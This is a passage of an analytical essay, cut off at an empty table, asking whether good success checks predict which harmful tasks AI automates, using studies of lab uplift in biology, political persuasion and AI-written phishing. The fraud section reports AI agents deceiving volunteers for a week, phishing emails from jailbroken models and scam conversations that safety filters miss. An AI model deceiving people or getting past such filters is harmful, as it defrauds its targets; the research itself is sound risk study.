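It's less clear that the success checks caused this difference. Active Site used objective measurements, such as an automatic count of living cells, and for one task participants could get laboratory results within 24 hours. But the attempts themselves could take days, so Karpathy's condition about efficient practice explains the result better than Wei's description of a good check does. The form of the answer also matters, because a novice can copy a model's answer onto a written test, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out.

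Novices would often have scored higher by copying the AI's answers. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Synergy, the joint score divided by the better of the two scores alone, was therefore about 0.5. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

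### Mistakes made before the experiment

A later analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND complicates a common reading of Active Site's result, that it proves laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to put into words). The analysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), examines the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

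One of the tasks began with choosing the right materials and method, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that the others lacked the hands-on skills. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people used a correct combination with a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate based on those 29 people was 41%.

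The models had often given wrong advice at this step. An expert could have spotted the error on screen, but a novice might spend days on an experiment that could not work. Part of the failure in the physical laboratory therefore came from a digital task that had a good check, which nobody applied. The 41% may overstate practical skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

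Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written requests better. The trial may therefore understate how much current models would help. Testing this would take another trial, and such checks are slow in biology. The first took eight weeks to run, and developers had released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published the results.

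### Robots that run the experiments

Automated laboratories can make checks cheaper. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 worked with a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells, a harmless and widely used process. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots prepared them, an instrument measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next batch. The test protein glows, so no person had to judge the result.

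In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that after six rounds the cost had fallen to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698. This is physical work with an automatic check, like Toner's example of materials research. If being physical were the main obstacle to automation, a general-purpose language model should have struggled to beat the best published result. Together with the agents' poor choices in LabBench, this result is the best evidence from biology that automatic checks matter separately from whether the work is digital.

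The evidence is still weak, because people helped GPT-5 a lot. Partway through, they improved two of the main ingredients and gave it internet access, data analysis software and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, and it is unclear how much of the jump came from practice. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, and GPT-5 had months to improve its mixtures while each LabBench agent had a single try.

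The experiment also shows how much work a reliable laboratory check can take. Each mixture went into four wells, and early on the results for identical mixtures typically varied by more than 40%. Averaging four measurements halves the random error to about 20%, so a mixture that was 10% better could easily go unnoticed. Staff then changed some of the ingredient solutions, which cut the typical variation to 17% and the error of the average to about 8.5%.

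Even then, the robots were using a substitute check. They tested most mixtures in tiny wells, but the record comes from larger tubes, which people prepared by hand and in which proteins form more easily. Among the six best mixtures, the cheapest produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in wells. The mixture that did best in wells produced 0.78 there and 2.77 in tubes. Some of the well measurements were very uncertain, but a search based only on them could have discarded the cheapest mixture.

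Smith and colleagues count 29,527 mixtures over six months, or about 160 a day. OpenAI's announcement gives a total of more than 36,000. A software test that takes one second could run 86,400 times a day on a single processor. GPT-5 received results in only six rounds, whereas a model attacking a simulated network can see the effect of many of its commands immediately. More robots would allow more mixtures per round, but each reaction would still take about 20 hours.

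This was iterative search on a single problem. Reinforcement learning would need laboratory results for a wide range of problems, most of which don't involve a fluorescent protein that makes success easy to measure. OpenAI acknowledges that the method has worked on only one protein and one production system so far, and that it still needs experienced people.

Other projects also depend on people. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 improved a harmless laboratory method by learning from real results, while scientists did the physical work. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University automated more of the work with AutoDNA, whose AI agents plan experiments and coordinate the instruments. But Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, handled some equipment failures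 and interpreted some results.

Simulating laboratory work removes the wait for results. For the GPT-6.2 system card, Sequitur Research tested how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out in a simulated facility, using harmless organisms. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human guidance after the start. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

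If such simulations were accurate, models could practise laboratory work almost as they practise programming. But a simulation includes only the failures somebody has built into it, and experienced scientists struggle to explain some of the failures in real experiments. This simulation also assumed an advanced facility with plenty of resources. A high score would show that a model can plan and adapt, but not whether the same plan works with real samples.

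Automated laboratories therefore bring conditions in part of biology closer to those in software, mainly for routine work whose results an instrument can read. Harmful work is also harder to test because responsible biologists can use only harmless substitutes for parts of it, whereas a cyber range lets testers run a complete attack safely. Results from these substitutes can't confirm that the parts would be dangerous when combined.

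### Advice without automation

AI can make biology more dangerous without automating any laboratory work, because a person can do the physical work with the AI's advice. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that we should not rely on inexperience to stop people from misusing biology. It distinguishes routine laboratory skills, which people can learn within weeks, from the expert judgement needed to diagnose unfamiliar failures, which takes years to develop. It argues that the simplest kinds of misuse require only the routine skills.

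Active Site's trial supports part of this argument. Among participants without AI, 55.3% learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected, but only 6.6% completed all three core tasks. This suggests that learning one skill in a few weeks is much easier than learning several. A real project would be harder still, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

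Small improvements matter when a single success could be catastrophic. If ten people in some population could succeed without help, a 1.4-fold uplift would raise the number to 14, even if AI automated none of the work. Verifier's law doesn't estimate this danger, because it concerns what AI learns to do, not how much damage each success would cause. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biology, one level below its "Critical" rating for hacking, even though the model can't do laboratory work on its own.

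Answer keys could also make AI a better adviser, because a developer can check much of its advice against questions with known answers long before anyone can automate the experiment. A good check on one part of the work may therefore increase uplift in another part that lacks one. Safeguards may not prevent this. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

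Exam scores can exaggerate how much a model helps a novice, who has to ask the right question and recognise a wrong answer. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them are changing.

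## Persuasion: a slow and noisy check with a cheap substitute

A persuader succeeds by changing what somebody believes, and researchers usually measure this by asking people what they believe. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader or read a message, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of a control group who talked about something else.

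Judged by Wei's list, this check is almost the opposite of the secret string in a cyber range. The persuasion check gives a graded score, so it can show that one attempt beat another even if neither fully succeeded. But it is slow, noisy and hard to scale, because every attempt takes several minutes of a person's time. A lasting change takes weeks or months to confirm, since many people drift back to their old view.

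### Telling 8 points from 10

Suppose one message shifts average opinion by 8 points and another by 10. To tell them apart reliably, a researcher has to show each message to roughly

n = 15.7 × (spread / difference)²

people. The spread is the standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of how much they vary. The 15.7 reflects two common standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist.

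If the spread is 34 points, about what Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, then n is 15.7 × (34 / 2)², or about 4,500 people per message. Much of that spread comes from views people already held, and the precision of the experiment's results implies that adjusting for earlier answers roughly halves it. At 17 points, n falls to about 1,130. If each person talks for nine minutes, comparing two messages takes about 340 hours of conversation.

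Testing whether the weaker message works at all would take only about 70 people per group, because the difference to detect is four times as large. But a model that already persuades people can improve only by learning which of its attempts persuade more. Training wouldn't have to settle every comparison, since random errors in a check mostly just slow learning down, but it would still need a great many conversations.

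Experience is a poor replacement for the survey. In a study described in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), political professionals and members of the public judged how persuasive 172 campaign messages were. Neither group did much better than chance, according to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*. US campaigns now run experiments. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of them, covering 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. That is about 800 people per advertisement, which is enough to show that a typical advertisement in the example works but not to distinguish 8 points from 10.

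Asking people how persuasive a message seems costs less than measuring its actual effect. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that these impressions rarely match the real effect. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on impressions when it rated its o1 model for persuasion. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks.

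### Nineteen models and 707 issues

AISI and several universities tested a better substitute in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), published in *Science* in December. The three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and had 76,977 participants counting repeat participation, or 42,357 different people. All were UK adults, and they talked with a model for nine minutes on average. The models ran the conversations alone, so the results concern automation, not uplift.

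Conversation worked better than a fixed text. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added 2.9 more. The study then compared several ways of making models more persuasive:

| Change | Added persuasion (points) | Change in share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different training by OpenAI | +3.5 | −12.5 |
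| Choosing replies with a model that predicts persuasiveness (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 for the most persuasive models |
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | +1.6 | Mixed |
| Training on the most successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 | – |

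At best, further training raised persuasiveness by 51% and instructions raised it by 27%, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

The predictor in the second row is a substitute check. It estimated how much each possible reply would persuade the person, and the system sent the reply with the highest estimate, without needing anyone to answer a survey first. Building the predictor still required the slow check, because it learned from tens of thousands of conversations whose effects the researchers had measured.

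Among open models, the predictor raised the average effect from 7.3 points to about 9.6. One small model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Training the same open models to copy successful conversations added almost nothing. Even a substitute check therefore helped more than imitation did, which is the study's best evidence that verifiability predicts improvement.

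The evidence has two weaknesses. Hackenburg and colleagues class the predictor as a form of training, but choosing among finished replies is iterative search, so the gain is weak evidence about training. The predictor also added only 0.6 points to the 9.8 that leading commercial models achieved without it. Those models' replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much. Or the predictor may have been able to spot poor replies but not to rank good ones, which would make it least useful at the limit of a model's ability.

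We can't settle the question from the largest gain in the table, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the newer GPT-4o. If people prefer answers they find convincing, ordinary training on human preferences already includes a weak substitute check for persuasion, though nobody designed it as one.

Simulated participants would be cheaper still, and a model could practise persuasion on them without involving real people. But they would be a useful check only if their opinions changed the way human opinions do.

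### What the predictor ignored

An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The most persuasive models and instructions generally produced less accurate claims. When told to focus on facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

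Packing a conversation with claims seems to make it more persuasive, and accuracy drops as a side effect. The false claims themselves don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The predictor's score didn't depend on whether claims were true, so choosing replies by that score did nothing to prevent the drop in accuracy.

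The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

### Skill learned from human writing

Models could write persuasively before anyone gave them a check for it. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, lists a paper titled "AI Model GPT-3 (dis)informs Us Better than Humans". The open models in the *Science* study are stronger evidence. Before the predictor was added, they had been trained only in general conversation, yet they moved opinion by 7.3 points. With that training held constant, larger models were more persuasive, by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase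 in computing.

Models probably learned this skill by predicting text that includes speeches, advertisements, newspaper columns and online arguments. That text may favor persuasive arguments, because people repeat the ones that worked for them. But the models themselves needed no feedback on whether they had persuaded anyone.

This counts against using verifiability to predict which harmful tasks AI automates first. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, argued for an immigration policy in a short conversation. It moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, while a video of a teacher, chosen because it had worked well before, moved it by 0.35. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is almost a year newer, could reliably complete hacking exercises only up to about 16 minutes long. The two standards differ, but at similar task lengths AI became capable of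 persuasion no later than hacking, even though the success check for persuasion is far worse. The supply of human examples would have been a better predictor of the order.

Verifiability may better predict how fast AI improves. The *Science* study's trend implies that ten times as much computing adds 1.6 points of persuasion, whereas the time horizon for hacking was doubling in under five months. But these measures have no common scale. Persuasion can't keep doubling as a time horizon can, because opinion can't move past the end of a 100-point scale and people may resist further persuasion well before that. Models have also continued to get more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not done in earlier work by Chen and colleagues.

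### Champions and canvassers

If imitation can only bring AI up to the level of its examples, AI should not clearly beat experts at a task without a good check. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

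| Human persuaders | Average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. This is roughly what we would expect from an AI that learned from human examples to argue as well as experts but writes faster than they can type. The AI's lead counts against the prediction that AI stays near or below the best humans on hard-to-check tasks, but it doesn't show that AI found better ways to argue.

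Coaching shows how little people can learn from a noisy check. Each debater could review about 20 of their own conversations and see how far each one had moved the other person. They could also practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. On average, they then moved people only one point further, which could be chance. If the answers were as noisy as in the earlier example, an average over 20 conversations would typically be off by about 4 points, too much for a debater to tell which habits worked.

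A model could learn from many more labelled conversations than a person can. AISI doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly for privacy and partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train persuasion models.

### Opinions and actions

Many persuaders want people to act, and a survey answer is a substitute for that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

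The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Focusing on information about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. A developer who used survey answers to improve a model might therefore make it no better at getting people to act.

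These correlations come from few cases, and with 15 combinations the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the two outcomes may depend on different people, because opinions changed mostly among those who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who did.

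Some actions are easier to check than opinions. A website records a signature at once, and a fraudster can see whether a message has brought in money. These checks are automatic and have little noise, though each attempt still needs a person to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used donations as a check of this kind when they compared AI with experts. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

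### Months later and outside the survey

Most of the effect on opinion fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The comparison with experts followed people for a median of ten months. Among those who answered again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The immediate survey correctly ranked AI above the humans, but the gap it measured was nearly four times the gap that lasted. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

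A more basic objection is that shifts in survey answers overstate real influence, because researchers pay people to listen. Velez and colleagues tested this by building a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

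The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.36, or about 12 points, for the single open conversation. One reason is that 40% of the eight-week group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the estimated effect on people who did encounter it was only 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing mention is also much weaker than a sustained conversation. People also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

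Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, argues that AI is nowhere near swinging elections through mass persuasion. The field experiment supports this for hidden persuasion by a chatbot company, though it tested only one issue and a deliberately restrained chatbot. It is weaker evidence about campaigns that can get voters into an open conversation. Chen and colleagues estimated that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but they judged ordinary campaigning much easier to expand.

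The objection lowers estimates of the harm, but it doesn't show that AI lacks the ability, because the open conversation worked well on the same group of people. It also shows how hard it would be to practise hidden influence. Velez and colleagues measured an effect barely distinguishable from zero, even with 2,566 people in the final comparison. At that precision, a developer would need about 140,000 people and another eight weeks to tell reliably that one hidden approach was a fifth more effective than another. The developer would have to use a substitute check, and nobody has shown that a reply that scores well in a paid survey also works as a passing remark in everyday use.

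## Fraud: a clear outcome that is costly to test

A fraudster tries to get money out of someone, and the money either arrives or it doesn't. That is much clearer than a change in political opinion, which researchers have to estimate from surveys. But to test an approach, a fraudster has to try it on a real person, wait days or weeks for the result, and risk alerting a bank or the police. If the attempt fails, the fraudster can't start over with the same person, who may now recognise the scam. Fraud is therefore a hard case for verifier's law, because success is about as unambiguous as in hacking but practice is slow and risky.

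### Money and clicks

Many scams begin with phishing, a message that tricks someone into opening a link or giving away information. A server can record a click immediately, which gives fraudsters a much faster check than payment. It is a substitute check, though, since most people who click never lose any money. The two checks do well on different parts of Wei's list:

| Property | Payment | Click |
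|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | High: the money arrived or it didn't | High for the click, low for whether the fraud worked |
| Fast | Low: days to months | Fairly high: minutes to days |
| Scalable | Low: each attempt needs a real victim and risks detection | Medium: a server can count any number of clicks, but each message needs a recipient |
| Low noise | Mixed: false positives are rare, but some successful deceptions bring in nothing | Low as a guide to loss |
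| Continuous reward | Medium: amounts rank the successes, but all failures look alike | Low, except as an average over many people |

A scam can deceive its victim without producing a payment. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports an interview with an 85-year-old retired doctor who had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A fraudster who measured success by payment would have recorded a failure.

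Payments are also rare, which makes them hard to learn from. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a payment. It used conversion rates from legitimate marketing instead, which have a median of 2.35% and range from 0.6% to 7.9% across industries.

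Suppose 10% of people click on one message and 12% on another, and 2.35% of those who click then pay. The formula used earlier for opinion surveys also works for yes-or-no outcomes, where the spread is √(p(1 − p)) for an average rate p. To tell the two messages apart reliably would take

- by clicks: 15.7 × (0.313 / 0.02)² ≈ 3,800 people per message
- by payments: 15.7 × (0.0508 / 0.00047)² ≈ 183,000 people per message.

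A test that counts clicks needs about a fiftieth as many people, but it helps only if the message that gets more clicks also brings in more money, which it may not. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a Utrecht University thesis, describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm that recorded clicks and completed actions separately. AI-personalised emails beat generic ones on both measures. But emails tailored to the individual led to fewer completed actions than emails tailored only to the organisation, possibly because so much personal detail made people suspicious.

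Asking people what they would do is even cheaper. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written phishing emails to 180 American workers, who knew what they were looking at. Each additional level of personal detail raised by 28% the odds that someone would say they would open the link, although wrong or out-of-place details put people off. The thesis used different emails and different people, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a cheap measure and a more demanding one could favour different messages.

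### Do AI-written emails match an expert's?

Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people, mostly students, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing. In one group, an AI tool searched for public information about each person, then wrote and sent an email without human help. The AI emails got as many clicks as an email written by human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in a journal in 2026, reports the same participants and results, so it is not a replication.

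A much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training.

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 101 | 7,741 |
| Clicks on a generic message | 12% | About 4% |
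| Clicks on human experts' targeted emails | 54% | 24.2% |
| Clicks on AI-personalised emails | 54% | 10.0% |
| Clicks on AI emails that a person could edit | 56% | – |

The smaller study can't establish that AI matched the experts. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the AI wrote a separate email for each person while everyone in the expert group received the same one. Czybik and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving their expert the same information about each person as the AI had. The expert spent seven minutes on each email and got 2.4 times as many clicks as the AI.

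But Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on local computers, and in an informal trial ChatGPT produced better profiles of the recipients. Only 100 people received the expert's emails, but the expert's lead is too large to be likely due to chance. The university had also warned its staff to expect phishing, which probably lowered every click rate. The study shows that small models do worse than an expert at this task, but not whether the best models do too.

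Czybik and colleagues also report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. Part of that gain comes from differences between the recipients. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most who received a generic one had none. Among people with public information, about 7% clicked on the generic AI-written email and 5% on the human-written one. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.5 to 2 times as high as these rates.

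*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier test on about 9,000 employees. AI-written emails, sent as if from inside the organisation, did about as well as human-written ones. Those emails were templates, so they were not personalised.

Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can deceive some older people but not whether they do so better than ordinary scams. Click rates are also noisy in small tests. None of the 33 emails written by OpenAI's model got a click, but that would happen about one time in five if every email had the overall 4.5% chance of a click.

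The models in these experiments had not practised on people's responses. As with political persuasion, they could write convincingly because they had learned from human writing. Their clearest advantage over the experts was cost. Heiding and colleagues paid about 4 cents per AI email, while a person took 34 minutes to do the same research and writing. Czybik and colleagues paid about 3 cents.

### A week with a false friend

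Romance scams take much longer than phishing. Criminals pose as a friend or partner for weeks or months, then persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside these operations, mostly victims of human trafficking, and five people the scams had targeted. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made first contact with targets or built their trust. Most of this work was scripted text conversation, which looks well suited to automation.

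The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust by itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, believing that both were human. One was a person and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

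This is evidence of automation, because the AI kept up a relationship for a week with no one writing its replies. It is weaker evidence that AI outperforms scammers. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did the job as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers may have months of experience. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may explain some of the difference. Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, which no scammer can do. And since the researchers could not ethically take anyone's money, they used the app as another substitute check, though installing a free app on a friend's advice is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

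### What reported losses leave out

The experiments can't measure losses in the real world. Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to figures from the FBI's complaint centre reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site. For the first time, the FBI separated out complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total.

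The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, but this doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which tend to cause large losses even without AI. Investment scams overall cost Americans $8.6 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, and romance scams cost another $929 million.

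Other counts differ widely. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. Its database includes reports from other government agencies, so its total may overlap with the FBI's. Most victims probably don't report the fraud. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that 15 million Americans were victims in 2025, and Gallup puts their losses at $68 billion. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports an FTC estimate that losses in 2024, including unreported fraud, could be as high as $195.9 billion. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so comparable totals for 2026 are still months away.

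None of these figures measures how much fraud AI has caused. A complaint mentions AI only if the victim suspected it, and victims often can't tell. In the romance experiment, nearly all the volunteers who briefly doubted the AI decided it was human after all. The FBI accepts that its AI figure may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it a floor. But it is a floor only for losses in which AI played some part, and only if the victims who blamed AI were right.

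Even a perfect record of when criminals used AI would not settle the matter, because some of those frauds would have succeeded without it. If AI plays a part in a share s of all losses, and those losses are k times what they would have been otherwise, then

share of losses caused by AI = s × (1 − 1/k).

Suppose every fraudster uses AI to tidy up messages and takes 10% more money as a result. Then s is 1, k is 1.1, and AI causes 9% of losses. Now suppose instead that frauds using AI account for only 4.3% of losses, but would have been impossible without it. AI then causes 4.3% of losses, less than half as much, although victims would notice it far more. The FBI's count is a rough lower estimate of s, and no published figure gives k. There is also only one year of data, which is too little to show a trend.

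AI companies can see some of what victims can't. Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and that Anthropic has published similar work. But each company can count only the misuse it catches on its own models. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-scam conversations through three commercial safety filters, and none of the filters correctly flagged any of them. One of the filters had caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which rely on threats. A friendly conversation contains little for such a filter to detect, so the companies' reports could easily omit much of the fraud that depends on trust.

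### Could criminals learn from their own records?

Fraudsters can learn what works without designing an experiment, because they see who replies and who pays. A large operation could collect many such results over the years. In the economic model of Farboodi and colleagues, automation spreads through data of this kind.

Criminals have a strong incentive to use such records, because better results bring in more money. Fear of creating evidence may not deter them much, since Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. Managers already revise scripts, and some share prompts that have worked well, although fewer than 35% of the insiders interviewed about AI described this. In these accounts, people learn what works and pass it on to other people, rather than training a model on payments.

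The records are less useful than their size suggests. A payment comes after hundreds of messages, often from more than one person, so operators can't tell from it which messages mattered. Learning is also slow, because if a scam takes eight weeks, only about six rounds fit into a year, however many conversations run at once. And operators drop unpromising people early, so the records contain little evidence of how those people would have responded to a different approach.

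Old results may also become outdated, because people learn to recognise scams, whereas the answer to a coding puzzle stays the same. Czybik and colleagues modelled their human-written generic email on ones the university had used in 2024, when 5.3% of scientific staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked. In the new test, 4.1% clicked. The researchers think awareness may have improved, though holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop.

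Clicks and replies arrive faster, so records of them would be more useful for practice. Heiding and Lermen suggest that attackers could test different models and messages on small groups before a larger campaign. Such tests could identify a very bad message, but Heiding and Lermen's own results show that chance could easily mislead anyone comparing a few dozen emails.

### Cheap words as a rival explanation

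Criminals may be adopting AI simply because it makes text, translation and voices cheap to produce. If so, success checks have little to do with it, and fraudsters are using general AI capabilities that developers built for other customers, much as they once took up email.

Insiders' accounts support this. All 34 people whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used it every day. They mainly used ChatGPT to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. These uses are uplift, since a person still ran each conversation. AI learned translation mainly by imitation. Insiders said operations had not automated whole conversations mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model.

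The economic estimates by Heiding and colleagues point the same way. They assume that a successful fraud brings in $136 on average. If 54% of people click and 2.35% of those pay, each email earns about

0.54 × 0.0235 × $136 ≈ $1.73.

A person who takes half an hour per email would earn $3.45 an hour, less than the average Russian wage of $5.47 that the study uses for comparison. An AI tool that needs one minute of human time per email would bring in about $100 an hour. The emails are equally persuasive, so all of the extra profit comes from saving time. The estimate overstates the profit because it leaves out the work of turning a click into money, but faster writing could still make AI attractive to fraudsters even if it never became more convincing.

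AI-generated voices have also become cheap. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which automated phone calls got people to reveal sensitive information. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, says the AI-related scams behind the FBI's figures include calls that imitate a relative in trouble.

The division of work inside romance scams is the hardest evidence to reconcile with a forecast based on clear outcomes. The final stage, when the victim pays, has the clearest result, yet scam operations give it to their most experienced people. Gressel and colleagues expect this to continue even as AI takes over more of the earlier conversation. A mistake at the final stage can waste weeks of work. Karpathy's conditions predict this division of work better than Wei's first property does, because a stage that nobody can repeat is hard to practise. Cost also predicts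 it, since automating a small group of specialists would save much less money than automating the 87% of staff who make contact and build trust.

If low cost is the main reason, AI should increase the number of attempts while their success rate stays about the same or falls. If criminals' results are working as a check, the success rate should rise over time. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints to the FBI rose from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025. That is a rise of 17%, and the average loss per complaint rose by about 7%. But neither number measures the success rate, because people seldom report the scams they ignored.

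## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Every field contains some tasks with good success checks and some without, so comparing whole fields would hide most of the variation. The table lists ten tasks instead.

| Task | Quality of the check | Assists or automates | Recent improvement | Real harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
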